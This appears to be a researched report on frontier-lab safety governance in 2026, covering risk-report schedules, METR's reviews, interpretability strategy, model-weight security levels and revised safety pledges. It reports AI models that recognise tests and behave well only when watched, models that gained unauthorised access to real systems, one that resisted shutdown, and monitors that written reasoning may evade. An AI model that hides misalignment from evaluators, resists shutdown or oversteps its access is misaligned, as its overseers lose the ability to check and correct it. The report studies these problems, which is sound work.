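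SB 53 sets a three-month interval for reporting, but a lab can propose a different schedule to the state in writing. The requirement covers summaries of "any assessment", so the law sets a timetable for reporting results but doesn't say how often a lab must test. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary commitment.

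A delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably now break California's law, which requires the transparency report to appear no later than the model. Calling the release "experimental", as Google did, could still matter, because the law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The EU code lets a company send its full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version first. The code also waives the six-month update if a more capable model is due within a month, so a lab that releases models fast enough might seldom have to review an old one.

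### METR's review of the August Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes the company's models as of 15 July. On misalignment, it first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then argues that dangerous misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if it occurred.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe being low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher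 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outside readers would suppose.

The reason METR found most convincing for Anthropic's conclusion gets weaker with every release, because each new model is meant to be more capable than the last. To replace that reason, safeguards and tests would have to improve at a similar pace.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it removed nothing. METR later got better access. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR's researchers use its internal systems much as employees do.

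METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives wider findings on this subject, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers can check little of the evidence. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Competition can therefore weaken outside scrutiny even when the tester has had enough time.

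These reviews came 97 and 113 days after the date the Risk Report describes. Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. METR's criticism arrived too late to affect the first use of the July models, but it could improve later assessments. Earlier METR reviews offer some precedent. In March, METR (2026) found weak reasoning in several parts of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and by then Anthropic had sent METR a revised version. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected Anthropic to publish changes.

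### Whether a fixed calendar helps

A regular report gives safety staff a deadline that doesn't change when a rival launches something. It also exposes problems that no product release would have. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he used to doubt the value of periodic reports but now thinks they reveal a lot of new information. The August edition is 186 pages long, and its disclosures include a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

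But safety deadlines can cause the same trouble as financial ones, as Anthropic has found. Its first policy, in 2023, called for an evaluation at least every three months. The company changed the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one would have pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also admitted finishing one set of evaluations three days late, on a deadline that involved no investor. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of trade-off between timeliness and quality, because it is much easier to tell whether a report came out on time than to judge how good it is.

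Three months is probably too short if labs must complete a full new round of tests for each report. The schedule is less of a problem if a lab can report that a long study is unfinished and carry it over to the next edition. SB 53 allows this because its summaries cover whatever assessments a lab has made. Anthropic can also do this in its reports, where it must explain any missed goals on its safety roadmap.

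A public deadline still doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. One goal on the roadmap, due on 1 October 2026, included thorough attacks on Anthropic's arguments that its models were well aligned. The company retired the goal that month and said it had carried out such attacks, though "not as extensively as we had intended". The deadline did lead the company to report the shortfall honestly, which is useful.

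The reporting calendar doesn't delay a model's release either. Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports with a separate analysis, and none of the three schedules requires a lab to wait for a slow human trial. To protect work on better tests, a lab would need to set aside staff and money for it across several reports. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February 2027 and will cover models newer than the ones METR reviewed. If the report still relies mainly on what those models can't do, either six months was too short to fix the weakness METR found or Anthropic spent the time on something else.

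## Interpretability research: from full explanation to near-term uses

A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over, so Apollo Research could learn little from Claude Opus 4.6's good behaviour. If researchers could read a model's aims from its inner workings, they wouldn't need to test it without its noticing. The most ambitious researchers hoped to explain everything that happens inside a network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up that goal in 2025, and Anthropic's has since moved much of its effort to faster work, with both teams publishing their reasons.

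### Taking a network apart

The long-term agenda is to break a network into parts that each represent something a person can understand, then trace how those parts work together to produce an answer. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives an early example from image-recognition models, where one unit responded to cars partly because other units had detected wheels lower in the picture.

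The approach worked badly on language models, because most of their units mix unrelated concepts. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere then made progress with sparse autoencoders. They record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and train a second network to rebuild those numbers from a few entries in a very long list of patterns. Many of these patterns, called features, match recognisable ideas, such as types of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more concepts.

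Researchers can test a feature by turning it up or down. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace circuits, which are chains of features that activate each other. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". By April 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

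Researchers can test how much the features leave out by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. If the features explained the layer fully, the model would work as well as before. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that one such replacement usually made a language model predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is rough, because it is hard to convert a drop in performance into computing power, but it suggests that the features were missing a lot. Studying circuits requires replacing several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

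### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei was still optimistic. He wanted something like a medical scan for AI models that would very likely reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. In one Anthropic experiment, a group of researchers deliberately put a flaw into a model and several other groups identified it, some of them using interpretability tools.

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that a reliable scan would exist within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan could come at least three years after the systems for which it was most needed. He hoped that chip export controls would give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that it could use part of that lead to let interpretability catch up. Even the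 whole lead would not close a three-year gap, though he expected partial progress in interpretability to help too.

Anthropic's nearer-term goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A lab might reach that goal without explaining a whole network, just as a doctor can detect many diseases without a complete theory of the body. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field and warned them that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

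### Google DeepMind's results

Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in September 2025. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team announced its change of direction less than three months later.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score mattered. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admits to having learned little in the first half of 2024.

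The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. Detectors built from their features mostly did no better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. They were much more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model has any facts about a particular person. Simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

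Nanda, Smith and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising them. Researchers measured the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about a test and on one about a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction may have removed more than the model's awareness of the test, and could itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this task than the single pair of prompts, despite years of work on them.

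Google DeepMind's researchers now try to tie each project to a task they can test on today's models. When they explore without a fixed task, they aim to check after two weeks whether the idea shows promise. They know that a good score on a task can be misleading. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" but miss any model that deceives people more carefully.

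Their long-term horizon is about ten years. They give special weight to work that produces results within two to five years, because they think AGI could arrive that soon, but they say they would want frequent feedback even if it were 20 years away. They also point out that newer models show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested, and that older methods struggle with models that reason at length or act on their own.

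### Anthropic's reasons

Some researchers at Anthropic were already working this way. Nanda and colleagues write that Jack Lindsey's group there had five people in December 2025, and they praise its work on the Sonnet 4.5 tests. A year later, Lindsey set out the new priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team.

One reason is that models put less of their reasoning into words. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before answering, and labs read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the need for monitors that read a model's activations directly more urgent.

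Lindsey also wants to explain specific incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because an outside testing environment was set up incorrectly. Five days later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. An investigator who can read only what a model wrote may not be able to tell why it acted.

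Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while methods that translate its internal activity into text are progressing well. Anthropic runs monitors based on these methods on models in use, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Amodei's goal for 2027 is therefore still some way off, and Anthropic has either a few weeks or about a year left to meet it, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year.

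Anthropic still does basic science, including research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations. Its researchers were still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), and Turner and colleagues published a study of a single-layer network that year.

In October, Anthropic published an improvement to its Jacobian lens, a method for reading which concepts a model is using partway through its work. The lens relies on measurements of how small changes in one layer's activations affect later layers. The original version averages these measurements over many positions in a text, including some very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations, takes a separate average for each group and learns to ignore most of the groups that give poor readings. It is better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's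 reasoning, such as "Texas" in the question about Dallas. This is methods research, but monitors could use the results soon.

### The effect of release dates

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal in its safety roadmap of using interpretability in its checks on each new model in a way that added "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It warned that the interpretability work might not be finished before a new model's release, which is the clearest written sign of a deadline affecting this research. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this part of the plan, compared with high confidence in the rest, and it repeated the warning in July.

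The harder part of the goal was to use interpretability to find things that ordinary tests had missed. When Anthropic retired the goal in October, it did not report whether the interpretability evidence in its system cards included any such findings.

A release date can push researchers towards faster methods even if no manager cuts their budget. Suppose one method takes three months on each new model and another takes a pair of prompts and an afternoon. Only the second can reliably produce results in time for the system card, so researchers who want to influence a release will tend to choose it. Over several releases, more of the team's experience and tools will suit quick methods. This fits the mismatch claim well, though the roadmap doesn't show whether rivals, investors or something else determined the dates.

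### Testing the explanations

Neither team gives financial pressure as its reason. Nanda and colleagues ask whether they changed course because they had to prove themselves useful to Google, and answer that they have a lot of autonomy and think this is the best approach. Their denial is weak evidence because they are Google employees. Stronger evidence comes from people outside the AI companies, who had no launch to support or shareholders to please and had already argued for something similar. They include Stephen Casper at MIT and Jacob Steinhardt, who now leads a research group called Transluce.

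A listed company and one that was then private reached similar views, which also counts against ownership as the main cause. But the two teams did not reach those views separately. Lindsey and Nanda both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), and Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's announcement. Researchers who share papers, results and friends may change their minds together regardless of what their employers want.

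Disappointing research results best explain Google DeepMind's turn. They came before the turn and concerned a method that several labs had used, and the team cut back most on that method. This explanation fits Anthropic less well. In April 2025 Amodei, considering much the same work, thought the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Both judgements could be reasonable, since sparse autoencoders had found millions of features but were still nowhere near a full explanation.

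Expectations about when powerful AI would arrive probably mattered at both labs too. Amodei feared that it would arrive before interpretability was ready, and Google DeepMind's researchers say that short timelines make them value faster work. The incidents at Anthropic came too late to have started the shift, but they would have given the team good reason to continue it.

Quarterly reporting fits poorly with the horizon Anthropic chose. Work that produces results in 6 to 18 months would contribute nothing to most of the next two to six quarterly reports. At its 2025 pace, Anthropic would launch about ten models in 18 months, so even the new agenda is slow by product teams' standards.

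A lab would also save little by dropping the long agenda. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it worldwide. If Anthropic employed all 200 at an assumed $1 million each per year, it would spend $200 million a year, about what it earned every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage of skilled researchers or chips would be a more plausible constraint than a shortage of money.

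The researchers may also be sincere without knowing everything that shaped the change. A company can give more staff and computing power to people whose work helps with the next model, without asking anyone else to change their mind. The team's stated priorities would then follow the company's needs, even though everyone on it could honestly say they chose their own research. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this. Records of how it divided staff and computing power between projects would help show whether it did.

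### The case for continuing

Some researchers think the turn is a mistake. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected in a comment on Nanda, Smith and colleagues' post that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. Historical examples can't easily settle the disagreement, because people forget the curious scientists who found nothing.

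Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Gao thought the long-term agenda was still viable despite reports that it had failed, and that researchers were finding circuits that were both simpler and more faithful to what the model does.

Quick methods can also stop working. Google DeepMind's team found out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted a shutdown by reading the model's chain of thought. The model had conflicting instructions, and it always complied once the researchers made clear that the shutdown came first. This method was efficient, but within about a year Lindsey was warning that written reasoning might reveal less. A deeper understanding of how models work might have lasted longer, though it could also go out of date if model designs change.

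A monitor may catch the kinds of deception its builders have learned to recognise, but only a nearly complete account of a model, which the long agenda seeks, could show that no other kind is there. Amodei hoped that such knowledge might let a lab block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time. An unfinished explanation can't rule out deception, because if researchers understand 90% of a model, the deception could be in the remaining 10%.

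The two sides partly agree. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should pursue basic science without a fixed goal, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They also admire a project Lindsey supervised, in which researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found anything definite. Their main complaint is that too many researchers choose this sort of work because they enjoy it. But Nanda and colleagues find it hard to tell whether too many people work on full explanation in particular.

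### Who could pay for it outside the labs

Universities are the obvious place for long-term interpretability research, and Amodei thinks it suits them because it resembles basic science and many parts of it need little computing power. The US National Science Foundation gave a group led by Northeastern University $9 million in 2024 for a computing service that lets academics study the insides of large, openly available models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA, the defence research agency, lead a research programme that would include interpretability.

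Nonprofit groups can also take on ambitious projects, but they may prefer other methods. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model, so that people could ask the system whether that model has an objective it wouldn't disclose. The system could take a long time to build, but people would not need to understand every part of the model's network.

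Start-ups have money but may not stay independent. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability company, about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in the work of one of its researchers, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If OpenAI bought the company, Goodfire's researchers would gain access to much stronger models but would have to accept OpenAI's launch dates.

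Roe argues that others will take up the work a listed company drops. This is more convincing for interpretability than for most safety work, because outsiders can do the kind of interpretability that the labs have moved away from. But Nanda and colleagues warn that very small models have quirks that may not carry over to large ones, so a university that fully explained a small network would still need a lab's help to test its methods on an unreleased frontier model.

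## Security hardening against theft of model weights

Only a lab and its suppliers can secure the lab's weights, although universities can take over some interpretability research. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, which was about $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the stolen model costs less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief can also train away the model's refusals, and the lab can't monitor how the stolen model is used, as Sella Nevo of the nonprofit research organisation RAND told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

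### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts, including staff of frontier labs and national security officials.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
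|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, qualified security staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
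| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) judged that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. They thought that developing and installing the most important measures might take about five years, or until about 2029.

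Other steps were much faster. Nevo and colleagues listed several urgent steps that labs hadn't fully taken, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and keeping every copy on a few monitored systems. Labs could complete most of these within about a year if they prioritized them, so long lead times can't explain why a lab had left such steps undone in 2024.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most controversial measures were those that would slow researchers down. Some experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. A lab that doesn't want to pay for SL4 can therefore find experts who consider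 it unnecessary.

### Why the top level takes years

In March 2026 a nonprofit group called the SL5 Task Force drafted a standard for SL5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only the measures that a lab must plan years ahead. The measures are meant to counter an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

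The measures have to change together because an attacker needs only one way in. An isolated network keeps out hackers on the internet, but an employee could still carry a copy out of the building, or a supplier could deliver a chip with a hidden flaw. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and warns that extra protection against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

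Under the draft, a lab would keep its most sensitive weights in enclaves inside an isolated network. Each enclave would be in a single building, and its connection would have a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second. The enclave could still send out more than 100,000 words of text a second, but a thief using the entire connection would need about 23 days to copy the weights.

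The same limit would obstruct the lab's own work. Labs spread large training runs across several sites, which have to exchange a lot of data, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit may make this impossible. One speculative alternative is to carry the data between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

The lab would also have to test and approve all code before it could run inside the enclave, including code for interpretability research, which needs direct access to the weights. A researcher who can now change a line and repeat an experiment within minutes might have to wait for approval each time. Tighter security could therefore slow other safety research.

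Chips are probably the hardest part of security hardening for a lab to speed up. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or physically attacks the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on a separate processor for this protection, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a lab has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip.

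Buildings need similar planning. The draft borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including requirements for double-door entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding against stray radio signals. A lab that rents computing power can't make these changes alone. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so any of those companies' sites that held Anthropic's most sensitive weights would have to comply.

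Staff would fall into five groups according to their access, with closer checks and monitoring for those with more access. Only people in the top group could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign agent without the government's help.

Sources of training data count as suppliers because an attacker could plant text that later makes a model misbehave. Under the draft, outside data would stay in a separate area until software and people had checked it, although there is no reliable way to detect such attacks yet.

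Thiergart and colleagues want labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This approach puts a lab in a race at less of a disadvantage, because it can prepare now and accept the slower research later. But they expect labs to need SL5 most when they come close to automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happened, SL5 would be available at least a year too late.

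A July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. NIST then published its own draft of basic security recommendations for AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

Protecting the weights would still leave a lab's research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar security levels for protecting these methods, but points out that a person can reveal some methods in a short conversation, which limits on network connections would not prevent.

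### Anthropic's security goals in 2026

Anthropic's roadmap gives dates for its security work and explains the changes. In February 2026 the company set a deadline of 1 April to begin one to three "moonshot" projects, ambitious research into protecting against the best-resourced attackers. Each project was supposed to answer its main open questions within six months.

| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
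|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April, with two projects |
| Mock secure research environment, Phase 1 | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Central, AI-analysed records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
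| "Leveling up across the board" | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due, with two areas added |

Anthropic's candidate moonshots also included continuous checks on staff in high-risk jobs and a trial in which even researchers would access models only through a software interface. Anthropic chose neither, though it may have worked on them outside the moonshot projects.

The mock environment was meant to show, on a very small scale, how the company would work under extreme security and how much productivity it would lose. Phase 1 was only an inventory of the necessary parts and a first estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It moved the resources to "Leveling up", a long list of smaller security improvements, because it expected them to improve safety more. The company also said that early discussions had made it doubt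 isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

The decision fits much better with a belief that powerful AI is near than with financial pressure. The resources went to other security work, which had a deadline more than a year away and was no more visible to investors than the mock environment. A company trying to impress investors would more likely have moved them to a product. The date alone would fit financial pressure, since Anthropic closed a $65 billion funding round later that month and filed its first listing papers on 1 June. Some caution about the first explanation is also sensible because Anthropic gave that reason itself.

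The reasoning has a weakness even if it is sincere. A lab that always expects powerful AI within two years will never start a security project that takes four. If powerful AI arrives in year five, the lab will have had time to finish the project but won't have started it. Thiergart and colleagues use similar forecasts to argue the opposite, that labs must start the slowest work immediately to have it ready by 2028 or 2029.

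In October Anthropic reported that it had built the mock environment and used it to test how much productivity it would lose in its normal work, but its public update gives no figures for the loss. It had also listed the security controls it needed and begun to introduce them. It had not focused on corresponding physical security, "in favor of other work". Anthropic also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but this is a much smaller step than isolating the research network and doesn't necessarily mean that the doubts had gone.

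The other moonshot, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, went better. An attacker who got into the company's systems might secretly replace or alter a model instead of copying it. Anthropic's prototype checks that each output came from a particular set of weights, and it already runs on the systems that serve customers. While building it, Anthropic also began adding digital signatures to all the text its models process internally. The signatures have revealed one rare and harmless fault.

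Inference verification protects against tampering but would not stop a thief from copying the weights. It needed no new buildings, and researchers could work as before. The mock environment dealt with the changes that make SL5 slow to reach, and Anthropic postponed that project and only partly completed it. This fits the mismatch claim about slow work, although the company's stated reason had nothing to do with money.

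On 19 October Anthropic also added platform security and physical security at data centres to the "Leveling up" goal. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more of its software directly on servers, without a cloud provider's layer in between. Cloud providers include guards, locks and much of the basic security in their service, which a company must supply itself when it builds its own data centres.

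Anthropic will count "Leveling up" as a success if it completes a "strong majority" of the list by July 2027. That is a strange test for security, because the company says in the same goal that security depends on the weakest link. Now that the moonshots are complete, the roadmap has no dated goal for isolating the research network.

### The narrower standard of May 2025

The roadmap replaced an earlier system in which Anthropic tied its safeguards to AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, the level for models that could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons, included a security standard. The company's plans for that standard, as described in October 2024, included clearance levels for staff, approval by several people before anyone could access the weights, and fake weights to trap intruders.

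On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. Among the insiders it might have to guard against, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence agency. The new version excluded all insiders under a state's control, as well as "sophisticated insiders" acting for themselves. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the second group covers employees with access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

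Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates. The notice gives no reason and refers readers to the policy's changelog. Whether the change was minor depends largely on how many employees had such access, and outsiders don't know the number.

Nevo gave Rodriguez an example of how quickly the risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. If 50 people can copy the weights, a lab is 98% sure that each is honest, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one steals the weights is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). At 99.9% the chance falls to about 5%, but no lab can measure its trust in employees that precisely. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the revised ASL-3 standard required less than SL3 in this respect.

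The timing suggests that Anthropic may have adjusted the standard to fit a launch. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company introduced the protections in anticipation of models that might soon need them. It could have delayed the launch if it couldn't meet the old standard, but no public evidence shows that it would have failed to meet it. The narrower promise also doesn't mean that the company removed any protection against insiders. Anthropic was private at the time, so a product deadline is a more plausible cause than quarterly reporting.

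### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other labs' commitments are harder to follow over time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compares the safety frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

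Google DeepMind's commitment depends on what a model can do rather than on a date, so nobody can use it to tell whether security work is late. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google did strengthen its security after finding that a version of Gemini was getting close to being able to help with damaging cyberattacks. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind for helping with the SL5 draft, but say that such help doesn't imply endorsement.

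A fair comparison is difficult because neither framework provides a record like Anthropic's. Anthropic's postponements are visible because it published its target dates. A lab that publishes no target dates could have delayed the same work for longer without outsiders noticing.

### Who gains from better security

A lab has a stronger commercial reason to protect its weights than to do most other safety work, because a thief could use them to take its customers. In 2024, Anthropic said that about 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas and that it expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. Mitch and colleagues describe the argument that this motive, together with a lab's reputation, makes government rules unnecessary.

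The more a theft would cost a lab, the stronger its motive to invest in security. If better security costs $300 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 4%, it pays for itself when a theft would cost the lab more than $5 billion. Anthropic took in that much about every 27 days in the third quarter of 2026, so a rival selling cheap access to a stolen Claude model could plausibly cause a loss of that size.

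A foreign intelligence agency that stole a model's weights probably wouldn't hurt the lab's sales, because it could keep the theft secret and use the model for its own purposes. Nevo gives the example of an enemy that hides a flaw in an AI system for use in a war, a flaw that costs the company nothing in peacetime. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

Frequent releases also shorten the time in which a theft hurts the lab. If a lab replaces a model after two months, the old model soon loses much of its commercial value, but it remains just as dangerous if it can help someone build a weapon. Pressure to release models more often could therefore weaken the commercial reason for protecting each one, even if the lab doesn't cut its security budget.

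Labs should therefore be fairly willing to pay for SL2 and SL3, which protect them from criminals and industrial spies, and much less willing to pay for SL4 and SL5. The commitments of 2025 roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic's standard fits less well in that it excludes insiders, because an employee who sold the weights to a competitor would hurt the company directly.

Short-termism could make the problem worse, because the costs of security appear in the accounts immediately and the thefts it prevents never do. Even a successful theft may stay hidden for a long time. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence placed a hidden entry point in a widely used program's updates. They had about 14 months inside government agencies and companies, including Microsoft, before anyone caught them. A lab that took as long to discover the theft of its weights could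 publish four normal quarterly reports in the meantime.

A stock market listing could improve security somewhat, because a publicly known theft would probably lower the share price and executives' pay with it. That gives managers more reason to prevent thefts that are likely to become known, but little more reason to stop a spy who leaves no sign. RAND's SL4 measures also include vetting investors, and a listed company can't choose who buys its shares on the open market. At Anthropic, the founders' voting control limits what such a buyer could demand.

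For a lab of Anthropic's size, lost time probably matters more than money. The $300 million in the example is less than half a percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If tighter security delayed a model and the company lost 5% of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be $850 million. SL5 also requires a lab to put security ahead of keeping its service running, so engineers couldn't connect outside equipment to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

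Competition makes such delays more harmful to a lab. Nevo argues that if only one lab invests heavily in security, it falls behind its rivals, and Mitch and colleagues make a similar point. Nevo also told Rodriguez that the software and chips used for AI were unusually insecure, partly because everyone was rushing to market. The rush involved suppliers as well as labs, and many of these companies had no quarterly results to publish.

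Mitch and colleagues studied seven US systems of security rules in other industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The creators of these systems believed that market forces alone would not produce enough protection. Binding rules for AI could reduce the disadvantage a lab faces from tightening security before its rivals, since domestic rivals would bear similar costs, but they could also slow US labs relative to foreign ones.

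Companies are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, so there is little time to decide which security features to include. A lab can tighten its login rules in a week, but if it builds a data centre in 2026 without shielding and separate networks, it may have to rebuild much of the site to reach SL5 in 2029.

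## Safety pledges revised and training runs paused

Security that takes until 2028 or 2029 probably won't be ready when a lab wants to train its next model. The lab can wait, or it can train the model anyway and change any promise it made to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models for safety reasons, and each has broken or withdrawn an important pledge.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

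In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

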